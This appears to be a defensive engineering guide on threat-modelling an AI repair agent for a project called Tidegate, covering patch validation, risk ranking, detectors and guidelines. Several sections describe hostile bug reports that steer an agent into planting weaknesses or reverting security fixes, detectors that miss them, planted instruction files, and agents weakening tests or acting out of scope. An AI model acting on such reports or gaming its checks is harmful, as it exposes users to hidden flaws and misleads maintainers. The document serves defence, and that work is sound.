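These rates come from tasks the researchers chose because the flaws were hard to locate, so an agent should do better on a flaw like Tidegate's, where the faulty line is easy to find. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 also predate August 2026, and later models may score higher. In November, Lbath and colleagues already rated restricted models as expert at patching and public models as capable. Their expert rating for checking patches is based on OpenAI's low rollback rate, which doesn't count faults that went unnoticed.

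### Replaying the exploit and its variants

Tidegate's acceptance test has six layers: the original PoC, variants of it, legitimate inputs, unit tests, static analysis and human review. The first four run the program. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes replay tests as complete but not sound, meaning a correct patch will pass them, but a wrong one may too.

A test that replays a PoC against a C program usually checks for a crash. Tidegate's flaw doesn't cause one, so its test can instead list every file on a disposable server before and after an upload, and count the exploit as working if a file outside the upload folder has appeared or changed.

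The next layer varies the exploit. PatchBench ran two fuzzers on the unpatched program for ten minutes each. One started from the PoC and followed its route through the program before branching off, and found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per vulnerability. The other explored the program more broadly and found four. Tidegate should therefore begin with close relatives of the known exploit, such as archives that use links, absolute paths, unusual encodings or a neighbouring folder with a similar name.

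The agent shouldn't see all of these variants, or it may write a patch that blocks only those. In the DARPA competition, most teams tested against a few exploits while the agent was writing the patch and against a larger set before submitting it. Tidegate can also have a second agent attack each patch, as Iranmanesh and colleagues do.

### Comparing legitimate uploads

A patch that rejects every archive would pass both exploit layers, so the third layer checks that legitimate uploads still work. Tidegate can use the list of files on the server here too, by defining a legitimate archive as one that the old version unpacks entirely inside the upload folder. For each such archive, the patched version must produce the same files with the same contents.

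The comparison should cover only results that a user could observe. Two correct programs may take different steps to the same result, so comparing their internal states can reject a good patch. Some programs also give different results from one run to the next. PatchBench ran the reference version three times and discarded any input whose result varied.

This layer caught faults that nothing else did. When Shen and colleagues removed it, the share of tasks that agents appeared to solve rose by an average of 8.1 percentage points. They read the 18 Codex patches that had failed only this layer, to check whether it was rejecting valid alternatives, and found that all 18 were wrong.

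### When no reference patch exists

PatchBench compares each patch with a version that the researchers had already fixed by hand. No such version exists for a new vulnerability. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patch with the vulnerable program instead, as Sarker and Lahiri do, but acknowledge that this is a weaker standard.

In mruby, the vulnerable version gave wrong answers on some inputs without crashing. The developers' fix changed those answers, so a test comparing its output with the old program's would have flagged the fix as faulty. On the same inputs, the test would have passed the agent's patch, which left the wrong answers in place. Comparison with the old program is therefore unreliable where the vulnerability also affected ordinary results.

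Tidegate can partly fill the gap with the maintainer's list of intended changes and the agent's lists of inputs to block and behaviour to keep, as in the system of Shi and colleagues. Any difference from the old version that isn't on the maintainer's list then needs an explanation. This works only if the lists are right, so the maintainer has to read the ones the agent drafts.

Tidegate can check a patch by unpacking the same archives with a well-tested archive tool and looking at every difference in the results. It can also have different models write separate patches and compare how they behave. If two patches treat an archive differently, at least one of them is probably wrong, and the maintainer knows which archive to examine. Agreement is weaker evidence that the patches are right, because models tend to make the same mistake near a crash.

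### Unit tests and static analysis

A project's existing tests rarely cover the exact behaviour that a security fix changes. Pogorelec describes a PHP bug with two possible patches, one that corrects the logic and one that raises an error for any unusual input. Both passed PHP's existing tests, and only the test the maintainers wrote for their fix distinguished them.

The Northwestern researchers collected such tests for 112 bugs. Patches from the newest Claude model they tried stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61% of the time. Some of those failures were unfair to the agent. In one case, a correct patch failed because a test the agent had added clashed with the maintainers' test file.

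For a new flaw, Tidegate's maintainer has to write this test, preferably before reading the agent's patch, since someone who has just read a plausible repair may test only what it already does. The agent should also receive clear instructions for building and testing the project. In the Northwestern study, such instructions alone raised the success rate on C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points.

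Static analysis covers code that none of the tests ran. Tidegate checks only new warnings, as Sajadi and colleagues did, but it shouldn't require two analysers to agree. A study needs that rule to keep false alarms out of its count, but a maintainer about to merge one patch has time to read every new warning.

### What remains for the reviewer

Some faulty patches will get through all of these layers. Shen and colleagues read the patches that had passed their full validation and found that 7.1% of Codex's, or about nine of its 126 solved tasks, still left part of the cause in place.

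Asking another model to review the patch would save time, and three of the DARPA finalists did so. The grading problems in 1Password's study suggest that a model's verdict should only prompt another look and never count as approval. Anthropic similarly advised 1Password to check patches by running them and to keep people who know the code as the final reviewers.

Expert review is slow. Zhang and colleagues paid $119.53 for Claude Code's patching runs and then spent a person-week checking the results. Tidegate's maintainer can't spend that long on every patch, so the automatic layers come first.

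The maintainer's main job is to find where the bad value or path first arises and check whether the patch acts there or only where the damage appears. For the upload flaw, this means finding every place in Tidegate that builds a file path from an archive entry. If the patch guards only one of them, the maintainer sends it back to the agent, even if every test has passed.

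## Ranking the threats and measuring the defences

Tidegate's maintainer can't deal with every threat before the next bug report arrives, so the threat model has to rank them. CyBOK's *Risk Management & Governance* (2021), part of a reference work on cyber security, describes risk in terms of an outcome that affects something people value and the possibility that it occurs. The third element is a formula that combines the two, and this formula causes most of the difficulty.

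Engineers often add ease of detection. In failure mode and effects analysis, a method from industrial safety, a team scores each possible fault for severity (*S*), frequency of occurrence (*O*) and difficulty of detection (*D*), then multiplies the scores:

*Risk priority number = S × O × D*

### Why multiplied scores mislead

In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) objects that such scores only rank threats. A threat scored 4 for likelihood is more likely than one scored 2, but nobody has shown that it is twice as likely, so multiplying the scores gives a number with no clear meaning.

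Suppose Tidegate's maintainer rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, giving theft of the publishing token 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, and a leaked private report 2 and 3. Multiplying the ratings gives 5 for the theft and 6 for the leak, so the leak ranks first. Some teams number the same five levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The theft then scores 1 × 16 = 16 and the leak 2 × 4 = 8, which reverses the order even though the maintainer's opinion of each threat hasn't changed.

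Ratings can also get the order wrong when the real quantities are known. Krisper retells an example in which one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably get the top frequency rating, so the bigger spill ranks higher. But the small leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the other.

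Cox (2008) found in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical table of frequency and severity ratings can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When frequent hazards are mild and rare ones are severe, the table can lead to worse decisions than chance. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* describes this relationship between frequency and severity as common in terrorism assessments. Tidegate's threats also fit it, since pointless reports are frequent and mild while token theft is rare and severe.

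The detection score is also a problem because, as Krisper points out, being able to detect a hazard doesn't make it less severe. Timing is what matters for Tidegate, since a failed test before the merge prevents harm but a log that reveals a stolen token an hour later does not. The maintainer should therefore ask whether an existing check would stop the threat before it does damage.

Krisper would replace the scores with estimated ranges and simulate the losses. *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities*, guidance from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, avoids numbers altogether. CERT/CC argues that numbers are most useful when data exist and people agree on how to measure, and that vulnerability management meets neither condition. It concedes that users find scores comforting even when the precision is false.

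Tidegate can use both approaches. It has figures for the cost of a repair, but almost none for how often attackers will target it. The maintainer can calculate with the measured quantities and describe the rest in words, giving reasons that others can challenge.

### Tidegate's ranking

This ranking is for Tidegate's first design, in which any report starts the agent and unreviewed code runs near the publishing token.

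| Place | Threat | Likelihood | Harm | Would a check stop it first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Theft of the publishing token | Has happened to a similar project | The thief can publish to every user | No, because the theft needs no merge |
| 2 | Faulty patch from an honest report | Expected regularly | Users trust a fix that leaves a hole | Sometimes |
| 3 | Weakness planted through a hostile report | Unknown, but cheap to attempt | The attacker knows where the hole is | Sometimes |
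| 4 | Flood of pointless reports | Already a problem for other projects | Lost hours and hurried reviews | Rarely, because each report looks plausible |
| 5 | Leak of an undisclosed report | Unknown | One flaw is exposed until users update | No, and nobody may notice |
| 6 | Poisoned or tampered model | Shown in experiments | Could affect many patches | Only if the patch checks recognise the weakness |

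Token theft comes first because it endangers every user.

Faulty patches from honest reports rank above planted weaknesses because most reports are honest and these often lead to faulty patches. A planted weakness does more harm per patch, so a few confirmed attacks on Tidegate would reverse the ranking.

A flood of pointless reports is more serious than a leak because it uses up the reviewer's time, which is a defence against the second- and third-ranked threats. A leak usually exposes one flaw for a limited time. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the curl project permanently closed its bug bounty after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. In March 2026, HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty programme because it could no longer keep up with the volume.

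The tampered model ranks last because the attack takes many steps and Tidegate checks every patch, whichever model wrote it. This placement is the least certain, since a weakness that the checks miss could appear in many repairs.

CERT/CC recommends that a ranking lead to decisions. For Tidegate, that means keeping the agent off until it cannot reach the token. The maintainer can reduce the threats ranked second to fourth while the system runs, if the available detectors are good enough.

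### What the detectors caught

A detector can examine the report before the repair or the patch afterwards. Przymus and colleagues tried both on their 51 hostile reports. The counts below come from their results table, which sometimes differs from their text. For example, when GPT-4.1-mini had to answer in a fixed format, it made 12 catches according to the text but 10 according to the table.

| Detector | What it examines | Caught, out of 51 |
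|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, asked whether the report is suspicious | Report | 24 |
| o4-mini, answering in a fixed format | Report | 18 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, asked the same question | Report | 12 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, answering in a fixed format | Report | 10 |
| Granite Guardian | Report | 5 |
| PromptGuard | Report | 3 |
| PromptGuard 2, LlamaGuard 3 and LlamaGuard 4 | Report | 0 each |
| GitHub Copilot's code review | Patch | 30 |
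| The project's own tests | Patch | 12 |
| CodeQL | Patch | 0 |

The ready-made filters did badly largely because PromptGuard checks for attempts to override a model's instructions, while LlamaGuard and Granite Guardian check for harmful intent. The Django report, for example, showed no sign of either.

The best filter, o4-mini, flagged eight of the ten reports that asked for leaky test code, eight of the 14 that planted a weakness and six of the 14 that reversed a security fix. It flagged only two of the eight requests for pointless maintenance and none of the five unrelated tasks.

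Copilot's 30 catches are security hints, which stop nothing unless someone reads and acts on them. On 17 patches, the low-confidence comments that Copilot hides included a security hint. The counts for each type of comment imply that at most 16 of the 51 patches had a visible hint. For reversals, Copilot gave hints on eight patches, at most two of which had a visible hint.

### What an accuracy figure hides

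Trad and colleagues tested detectors on a mixture of hostile and honest cases from SWEADV. They report accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, and F1, which ignores honest cases that the detector correctly left alone:

*F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)*

*TP* is the number of hostile cases flagged, *FP* the number of honest cases flagged, and *FN* the number of hostile cases missed.

| Detector | Average accuracy | Average F1 |
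|---|---|---|
| Models reading the report, with guidance on warning signs | 62.3% | 70.9% |
| Static analysis of the patch | 39.4% | 37.0% |
| Models reading the patch and the static analysis results | 55.4% | 61.8% |
| Models reading the report, the patch and the static analysis results | 65.9% | 72.4% |

Chen and colleagues' test of a harmful-content detector shows why accuracy needs a second measure. The test used equal numbers of hostile and honest reports. The detector caught practically none of the attacks, so its F1 was 0.00, but its accuracy was still 50% to 52% because half the reports were honest.

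Trad and colleagues don't state what share of their cases were hostile, but the accuracy and F1 of their best combined detector imply that it was more than half. A detector that flagged every patch would therefore have an accuracy above 50% and an F1 above 67%. It would beat static analysis on both measures, and would also beat the models given only the patch and the analyser's results on F1.

Their results do suggest how to use a model better. Guidance on warning signs raised the average accuracy on reports from 44.5% to 62.3%. Detectors did best when they could compare the change requested in the report with the change made by the patch. Models reading the patch did much better than static analysis on path traversal, Tidegate's type of flaw, but static analysis was stronger on dangerous function calls named in its rules.

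A high score on one set of attacks may not carry over to another. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given the report, the patch and the static analysis results, was 98.1% accurate on reports that Trad and colleagues rebuilt from SWExploit, but 75.8% on SWEADV. In Chen and colleagues' own test of SWExploit, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60% to 71%.

Chen and colleagues also tried a filter based on perplexity, which did worse than random guessing. When a model rephrased each report before the repair, the share of vulnerable patches fell by only two percentage points. None of these studies tested the newest models of late 2026 as detectors, and those may do better.

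### Detectors that miss the same attacks

Tidegate could run the best filter on each report and then have Copilot review each patch. In Przymus and colleagues' test, the filter missed 27 of the 51 attacks and Copilot missed 21. If their misses were unrelated, the share of attacks stopped by at least one of them would be:

*1 − (27/51 × 21/51) = 78%*

That would be about 40 attacks, but the actual number was 35, or 69%. (The 35 comes from the paper's table; the breakdown in its text adds up to 33.) Copilot missed 59% of the attacks that the filter missed and only 21% of those that the filter caught, so the two tend to miss the same attacks.

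The type of report explains most of the overlap. Both detectors tend to miss requests that don't look like a security matter. Both missed all five unrelated tasks, and each caught only two of the eight requests for pointless maintenance. Repeating the calculation separately for each type of report gives about 36 attacks stopped, close to the actual 35.

The project's tests caught three of the 16 attacks that got past both the filter and Copilot. They would have caught about four if their misses had been unrelated to those of the filter and Copilot. The numbers are small, but the tests added nearly as much as an independent check would, probably because they run the code instead of judging whether it looks reasonable.

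*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that several independent agents, possibly built on different models, should all have to approve a change. This helps only if at least one of them notices the defect.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often model judges make the same mistakes. They used a standard formula for the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*:

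*n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

Ten judges built on smaller open models had a correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was 0.56 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, so those three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Each of the three was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

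These judges compared pairs of answers, so the exact figures may not apply to patch review. The formula measures information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

It is unclear whether using models from different companies reduces shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors between models from the same company, but the company made almost no difference among Hossain and colleagues' strongest judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge.

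*Refute-or-Promote* describes an extreme case in which more than 80 agents, including some assigned to argue against the finding, unanimously endorsed a nonexistent vulnerability in the OpenSSL encryption library. A single test on the running code disproved it. For Tidegate, a check that runs the patch is therefore probably more useful than another model's opinion.

### Why most alarms are false

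A filter's detection rate doesn't tell the maintainer how likely a flagged report is to be hostile. That also depends on how many reports are hostile to begin with. If *m* is the hostile share, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then:

*Share of flagged reports that are hostile = dm / (dm + f(1 − m))*

Suppose Tidegate receives 1,000 reports, of which ten are hostile. The best filter catches 47% of the hostile reports, or 4.7 on average. With an assumed false alarm rate of 5%, it also flags 49.5 of the 990 honest reports. About 9% of the flagged reports (4.7 of 54.2) are therefore hostile.

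Przymus and colleagues measured false alarms on 100 real reports from the requests project. The best filter wrongly flagged three valid reports. At that 3% rate, about 14% of Tidegate's flagged reports would be hostile. With so few false alarms in the sample, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 8%. GPT-4.1-mini flagged 34 of the 100 when it answered freely. At that rate, and with its lower detection rate, fewer than 1% of the Tidegate reports it flagged would be hostile.

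If Tidegate rejected every flagged report, it would lose about ten honest reports for each hostile one it stopped. Many of the lost reports could be security reports, since those describe dangerous behaviour. When answering in a fixed format, both models flagged a user's question about bypassing a security check.

The filter is more useful for deciding what to read first. In the example with 5% false alarms, it flags about 5% of the reports, and these include almost half of the hostile ones. At five minutes each, the maintainer could check the flagged reports in four and a half hours, whereas reading all 1,000 would take 83 hours. The maintainer still can't treat the rest as safe, because the hostile share among unflagged reports only falls from 1% to about 0.6%.

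Przymus and colleagues measured false alarms only for the filters they wrote prompts for. We don't know how often Copilot's security hints are wrong on ordinary patches, so the filter and Copilot together, which reached 69%, may raise many more false alarms than the filter alone.

### What an attack costs each side

Przymus and colleagues also measured the average cost of writing a hostile report, checking it with the best filter and running the repair.

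| Step | Cost per report | Cost of 1,000 hostile reports |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker writes the report | $0.000295 | About $0.30 |
| Project filters it | $0.00268 | About $2.70 |
| Project runs the repair | $0.87 | About $870 |

The project would spend almost 3,000 times as much on repairs as the attacker spent on reports. The repairs would cost $2,810 at the $2.81 per attempt that 1Password measured with a newer model. The attacker's figure covers only computing, not the work of designing the attack or the price of any fake accounts.

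Filtering is worth the money during such an attack. If the filter stops 47% of the 1,000 reports, Tidegate spends $2.70 to avoid about $409 in repairs, but it still pays for repairs on the other 530 reports.

The larger cost doesn't appear in the table. At 15 minutes per patch, reviewing 1,000 patches would take the maintainer 250 hours.

### Rate limits, trusted reporters and attention

A rate limit on each account does little against an attacker who has many accounts. Przymus and colleagues add that a few well-written reports would not reach the limit anyway. Tidegate should therefore cap the total number of repairs each week. With a cap of 20 and the $2 limit per repair that Przymus and colleagues used, it would spend at most $40 a week, and reviewing the patches would take about five hours. The cap limits spending and review time, but a hostile report that gets one of the 20 places is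 as dangerous as before.

A flood of reports could also fill all 20 places and shut out honest users. Tidegate can reserve some places for trusted reporters, whose earlier reports the maintainer has confirmed. Exempting trusted reporters from the filter can also raise the share of alarms that are real. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 reports come from trusted reporters, and all ten hostile reports are among the other 400. If Tidegate filters only those 400, it gets about 24 alarms instead of 54, and 19% of them are real instead of 9%.

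That calculation assumes that no trusted reporter is hostile, which would be false if someone stole a trusted account. Trusted reporters can have a faster route to the agent, but the patches that result from their reports should go through the same tests and review as all others.

Tidegate's maintainer should focus on where the automatic checks are weakest. Of the 14 reports that asked for a reversal, five got past both the best filter and Copilot. The maintainer should read any patch that removes or loosens a security check, even if no detector has flagged it, and should open Copilot's hidden comments on it. A patch that fails the tests can go back to the agent without the maintainer reading it.

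### Recording the risk that remains

Some hostile reports will get through all of this, so Tidegate needs a written record of the risk it has decided to accept. An entry for reversed security fixes could look like this.

| Part of the entry | What the maintainer writes |
|---|---|
| Threat | A plausible report leads the agent to undo an earlier security fix |
| Defences in use | Filter, Copilot review, project tests, and a person who reads every removed check |
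| Evidence | In Przymus and colleagues' test, 5 of 14 such reports got past the filter and Copilot, and failing tests would have stopped 2 of those 5 |
| Not known | How often anyone will try this at Tidegate, and how many reversals the reviewer would notice |
| Decision | Accept the risk while a person approves every merge |
| Responsible person | The maintainer, with the date of the decision |
| Look again when | The model, filter or reviewer changes, or a reversed fix reaches the main branch |

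Three of the 14 reports got past the filter, Copilot and the tests. That is 21%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 50%, so the entry gives counts instead of a percentage.

The entry should include a defence only once it is running. If the maintainer plans to recruit a second reviewer next month, the record should describe the risk with one reviewer until the second one starts. CERT/CC also asks that an interested non-expert be able to follow the reasons for a decision, so that others can find mistakes in it. For Tidegate, that non-expert could be a new volunteer who takes over the project.

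The record should keep each threat's original rank beside its current one. Once the agent's machine holds no credentials and publishing runs on a separate machine, token theft becomes much less likely, and faulty patches from honest reports become the top threat. But a stolen token would do as much harm as before. If someone later gives the agent a publishing credential to save time, token theft becomes the top threat again.

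## Turning the threat model into guidelines

Tidegate's ranking shows the maintainer which threats matter most, but it doesn't help a volunteer decide what to do with the next pull request. Guidelines can do that, as long as someone can check whether people follow them.

### The four parts of a usable guideline

A usable guideline names the threat it answers, the requirement, the person responsible, and a test that shows whether the project meets the requirement. Naming the threat lets a later volunteer drop the rule once the threat is gone. One person should be responsible because a rule that belongs to everybody is easy to skip. The test must be able to fail, as with Tidegate's objectives.

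"Review AI-generated code" contains only a requirement, and a quick glance at the patch would satisfy it. It doesn't name a reviewer or say what to look for. Its scope is also wrong, because a patch that undoes a security fix does the same harm if a volunteer copies the agent's suggestion by hand. Suppose that Tidegate has now recruited its second reviewer. For this one threat, the rule could become:

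| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Threat | A plausible report leads someone to remove or loosen a security check |
| Requirement | Before the merge, the reviewer finds the commit that added the check and writes down why Tidegate no longer needs it |
| Responsible person | The second reviewer |
| Test | Twice a year, by prior agreement but without notice, the maintainer opens a pull request that undoes an old fix. Tidegate fails if the reviewer approves it. The maintainer never merges it |

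An exploit path left open needs a different requirement and test, so one vague rule becomes several. To keep the list short, Tidegate should write guidelines only for threats in its ranking. It can also decide when not to use the agent. In the column by Pasquale and colleagues, Marcelo d'Amorim points out that reviewing a small patch may take more work than writing it. The maintainer could therefore fix a two-line flaw by hand, provided the patch goes through the same checks.

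### What published guidance covers

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free software security advice, lists the ten main risks for applications built on language models (2025 edition) and has a separate list for agents (December 2025). In March 2025, NIST, the US standards institute, published AI 100-2, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. NIST's SP 800-218A (2024) adapts general advice on secure software development to AI. EN 304 223, a standard from the European standards body ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI systems.

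The Open Source Security Foundation's guide (OpenSSF, 2025) is narrower and covers the instructions developers give to AI code assistants. In *New OpenSSF Guidance on AI Code Assistant Instructions*, Balter and Wheeler (2025) explain that models learn from a lot of insecure code, so developers have to request secure code explicitly. A related OpenSSF course, *Secure AI/ML-Driven Software Development (LFEL1012)*, also covers human review, caution about new dependencies, and ways to handle poor proposals from outsiders.

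| Guidance | Data | System design | Patch acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's list for language models | Poisoned data, leaks and untrustworthy suppliers | Limits on what the model may do and spend | A warning that models suggest unsafe code |
| OWASP's list for agents | Poisoned memory and context | Hijacked goals, misused tools, excessive privileges and unexpected code execution | A warning that people trust agents too readily |
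| NIST AI 100-2 | Detailed accounts of poisoning and privacy attacks | Advice to assume that untrusted text can hijack a model | Nothing specific |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Checks on training data and protection of model weights | Secure development environments | An assumption that developers check all source code, whether a person or a model wrote it |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Records and protection of data, models and prompts | Threat modelling, access control, human oversight and monitoring | Tests of the AI system, but not of each patch it writes |
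| OpenSSF | Supply-chain safety | Mainly the assistant's instructions, not its permissions | Instructions to write secure code, with human review and tests in the course |

None of these documents requires developers to replay the original exploit before accepting a patch. SP 800-218A comes closest, because the framework it extends includes finding a flaw's root cause and looking for similar flaws elsewhere. The documents have to cover every kind of AI system, and most AI output has no test as clear as checking whether a working exploit fails after the patch. A repair project has that test, so it can set a stricter standard than general guidance does.

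The guidance has two other gaps for Tidegate. Its advice on prompt injection is mostly about text that gives the model instructions, so it offers little help with a bug report that misdescribes the software. It also barely covers keeping a flaw secret during repair. ETSI's standard requires a policy for disclosing vulnerabilities, but this concerns flaws in the AI system itself.

### Advice written for repair

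Czarniak comes closer to what Tidegate needs. He would limit a repair agent in a CI/CD pipeline to opening pull requests. The pipeline reruns the proof of concept and the ordinary tests on each one, and an engineer then checks the logic. He also advises limiting the time and number of attempts, so that an agent can't spend the whole budget on one dead end, and rolling back bad releases automatically.

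Czarniak recommends two layers of checks on the agent's input. The first is a policy engine, a program that applies fixed rules at a point all traffic must pass through. The second is a guard model, a language model that looks for sensitive data and malicious instructions. This order suits Tidegate because persuasive text doesn't affect the result of a fixed rule. The guard model deserves less trust because ready-made ones caught almost none of the hostile bug reports that Przymus and colleagues wrote, although they may do better against injected instructions.

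Przymus and colleagues make four recommendations:

- filter reports with a model that has a project-specific prompt and answers in a fixed format
- run the agent and its tests in isolation
- make the warnings from review tools easier to see
- avoid relying too heavily on combinations of detectors, because their false alarms add up

They also want a person to review the results. Their first recommendation, to use a fixed format, has a drawback, since their best filter caught fewer hostile reports when it answered that way. But the format also reduced its false alarms from three to one in 100 real reports. If 1% of Tidegate's reports were hostile, this would nearly double the share of alarms that are correct, to about 26%. That would suit a maintainer with little time, although a difference of two false alarms could easily be chance.

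### Do standing instructions work?

The easiest way to apply a rule is to put it in a file that the agent reads at the start of every session, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code or AGENTS.md for many other agents. Przymus and colleagues suggest rules such as never reverting the fix for a known vulnerability, but note that GitHub's documentation doesn't show how such instructions affect security. Newer studies have measured the effect of similar instructions on agents that write new code, but none tested the rule against reverting fixes, or a repair agent that receives a hostile report.

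*PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir et al., 2026) tested three coding agents, all using the open model Qwen3.6, on Python tasks that tend to lead to vulnerable code. The table shows how often they wrote code that worked but was vulnerable.

| Guidance given to the agent | Working but vulnerable code |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| A one-line security reminder | 25.3% |
| All 218 of OWASP's secure coding principles | 24.2% |
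| Only the relevant OWASP principles | 23.3% |
| The relevant principle, rewritten for that type of code | 16.7% |
| Guidance written for the task itself | 6.9% |

The small improvements from the reminder and the published principles could be due to chance. Rewriting a principle for the type of code made a measurable difference. Guidance for a single task worked best, but writing it requires knowing the vulnerability in advance. These results support OpenSSF's advice to keep instructions concise, specific and actionable. OpenSSF also doesn't generally recommend telling a model to act as a security expert, according to the trade publication The Stack.

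Guo and colleagues also ran Codex with Qwen3.6 on 48 feature requests from real Python repositories, but there no set of principles made its code significantly more secure. At most 13.5% of its working code was secure under any condition. Many of these tasks required knowing how the project enforces security. The agent also took a median of 108 actions per task, compared with nine on the short tasks, and made most of its edits long after it had last read a principle. Tidegate's repairs are more like the repository tasks than the short ones.

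Stronger models respond differently to instructions. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) found that a general request to follow good security practice substantially improved web applications that three newer models wrote from scratch. But the agents copied flaws from existing code. In C and C++ projects, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code 91% of the time when similar code nearby was secure and 42% when it wasn't. In a related test with web applications, a warning about bugs in existing code removed the harm from those bugs for Claude Opus 5, reduced it for GLM 5.3, and made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol.

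Asking the agents to follow the project's existing style made them copy more flaws. With GLM 5.3, this instruction doubled the security loss caused by insecure neighbouring code, from 4.5 to 9.0 percentage points. Tidegate's instruction file should therefore limit style requests to formatting, which a formatter can handle anyway.

*Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (Yan, Vaidya et al., 2025), which tested older models, had each model write its own security warnings before it wrote the code. This reduced insecure code by 1.9% on average and by 12.4% for GPT-4o.

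Instructions also have drawbacks. Research cited in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) found that instruction files raised running costs by over 20% without significantly improving agents' success. A badly worded rule can even break working code. One of Guo and colleagues' principles recommended a particular way to fill in templates, and Codex applied it to templates that used a different notation. When Codex had opened that principle, its runs failed their functional tests 72% of the time, compared with 33% for its other runs.

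An attacker who can edit the instruction file might use it to weaken patches. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) tested this with planted files that presented safety checks as bad engineering. The share of secure code changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The study ran each task only once per condition, so it doesn't show that the attack is harmless. The paper recommends reviewing these files as carefully as code.

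The larger problem is that a written rule doesn't block anything. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files and found that only about 4% to 16% of the security rules collected from them had a matching control in Claude Code. For example, a permission setting can block a specific publishing command, but the built-in controls can't enforce a ban on committing secrets because they can't read what a commit contains. Wording can still affect what an agent attempts. Yan cites a test in which deleting one sentence about the agent's permitted scope raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1%.

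Tidegate should keep a few instructions, each written for one type of code. The instruction for archives would cover any code that builds a path from an entry name. It would require the final path to be inside the upload folder, but still allow links that lead to files in that folder. The maintainer should run the same repairs several times with and without each instruction. In Santos de Moura and colleagues' test, about one pair of runs in seven differed in security, with as many gains as losses, so a single run is weak evidence.

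For "never revert a security fix", Tidegate also needs a script that keeps a list of the lines earlier security fixes added and flags any patch that changes them. The script won't catch a patch that leaves those lines in place but makes the program skip them, so Tidegate has to replay the old exploits too.

### Tidegate's guidelines

The last column of the table shows what supports each defence. "Measurement" means a study tested the defence or something close to it. "Incident" means an attacker exploited its absence in a real project. "General practice" means the rule rests only on ordinary security advice. Measuring a threat doesn't count as measuring the defence against it. For example, Przymus and colleagues showed that reversals work, but nobody has measured how many Tidegate's script would stop.

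| Area and threat | Requirement | Responsible person | Test | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake: strangers start repairs and spend the budget | Only the maintainer can start a repair, up to 20 a week | Maintainer | File a report from a new account, then request a 21st repair; neither should start the agent | Incident |
| Intake: hidden text instructs the agent | A script removes text that human readers can't see | Maintainer | Hide a harmless marker in a report and search the agent's input for it | Measurement |
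| Data: a private report leaves the project | Reports from the private channel go only to the local model | Maintainer | Send in a fake private report with a unique string and search outgoing traffic for it | General practice |
| Isolation: untrusted code steals the publishing token | Each run uses a new virtual machine with no credentials and no cache shared with the publishing job | Second reviewer | Have a harmless program look for a fake token and leave a file for the next run; both attempts should fail | Incident |
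| Patch acceptance: an exploit path stays open | Known exploits and variants hidden from the agent work on the old code and fail on the new | Maintainer | Submit an old patch known to be incomplete; the checks should reject it | Measurement |
| Patch acceptance: legitimate uploads break | Legitimate archives unpack as before, apart from changes listed in advance | Maintainer | Submit a patch that rejects every archive containing a link; the checks should reject it | Measurement |
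| Patch acceptance: the agent weakens a test | The final check uses approved tests, not the agent's copies | Second reviewer | Submit a faulty patch that also deletes the test it fails; it should still fail | General practice |
| Merging: a patch undoes a security fix | The script flags the change, and the reviewer records why the old check can go | Second reviewer | Open an unannounced trial patch, as described above | General practice |
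| Merging: bad code reaches users at once | A person approves each merge and starts each release separately | Maintainer | Merge a harmless change and confirm that no release follows | Incident |
| Disclosure: public code reveals the flaw early | The fix and the release become public together | Maintainer | Compare the two times after each security release; a gap of over an hour is a failure | General practice |
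| Records: nobody can trace a bad patch | A script signs a record of the report, model version, checks and approver, and stores a copy outside GitHub | Second reviewer | Pick a merged patch at random and rebuild its history from the copy | Incident |

The measurements behind the two rules on exploits and legitimate uploads come mostly from C and C++ programs that crash, so they may not fully apply to a web framework. For the rules based only on general practice, Tidegate's own test results are the best evidence available.

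These tests also depend on ordinary engineering. In the column by Pasquale and colleagues, Jonathan Spring argues that an organisation needs good documentation, adequate tests and repeatable builds before it starts automated repair. If Tidegate's build failed at random, the maintainer couldn't tell whether a failure came from the patch or the build system.

### When to revise the threat model

A new model can change how the agent behaves even if nothing else changes. A hosted model may also change without notice, so Czarniak advises pinning the exact version and testing again when the provider retires it. Tidegate should rerun its trial reports and known bad patches on each new model. It should also retest its instruction file, because instructions developed with one model may help another less. Principles that Guo and colleagues developed with Qwen3.6 raised the share of another model's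 working code that was secure from 81.9% to 97.3%, but principles developed with the other model raised Qwen3.6's share only to 86.5%.

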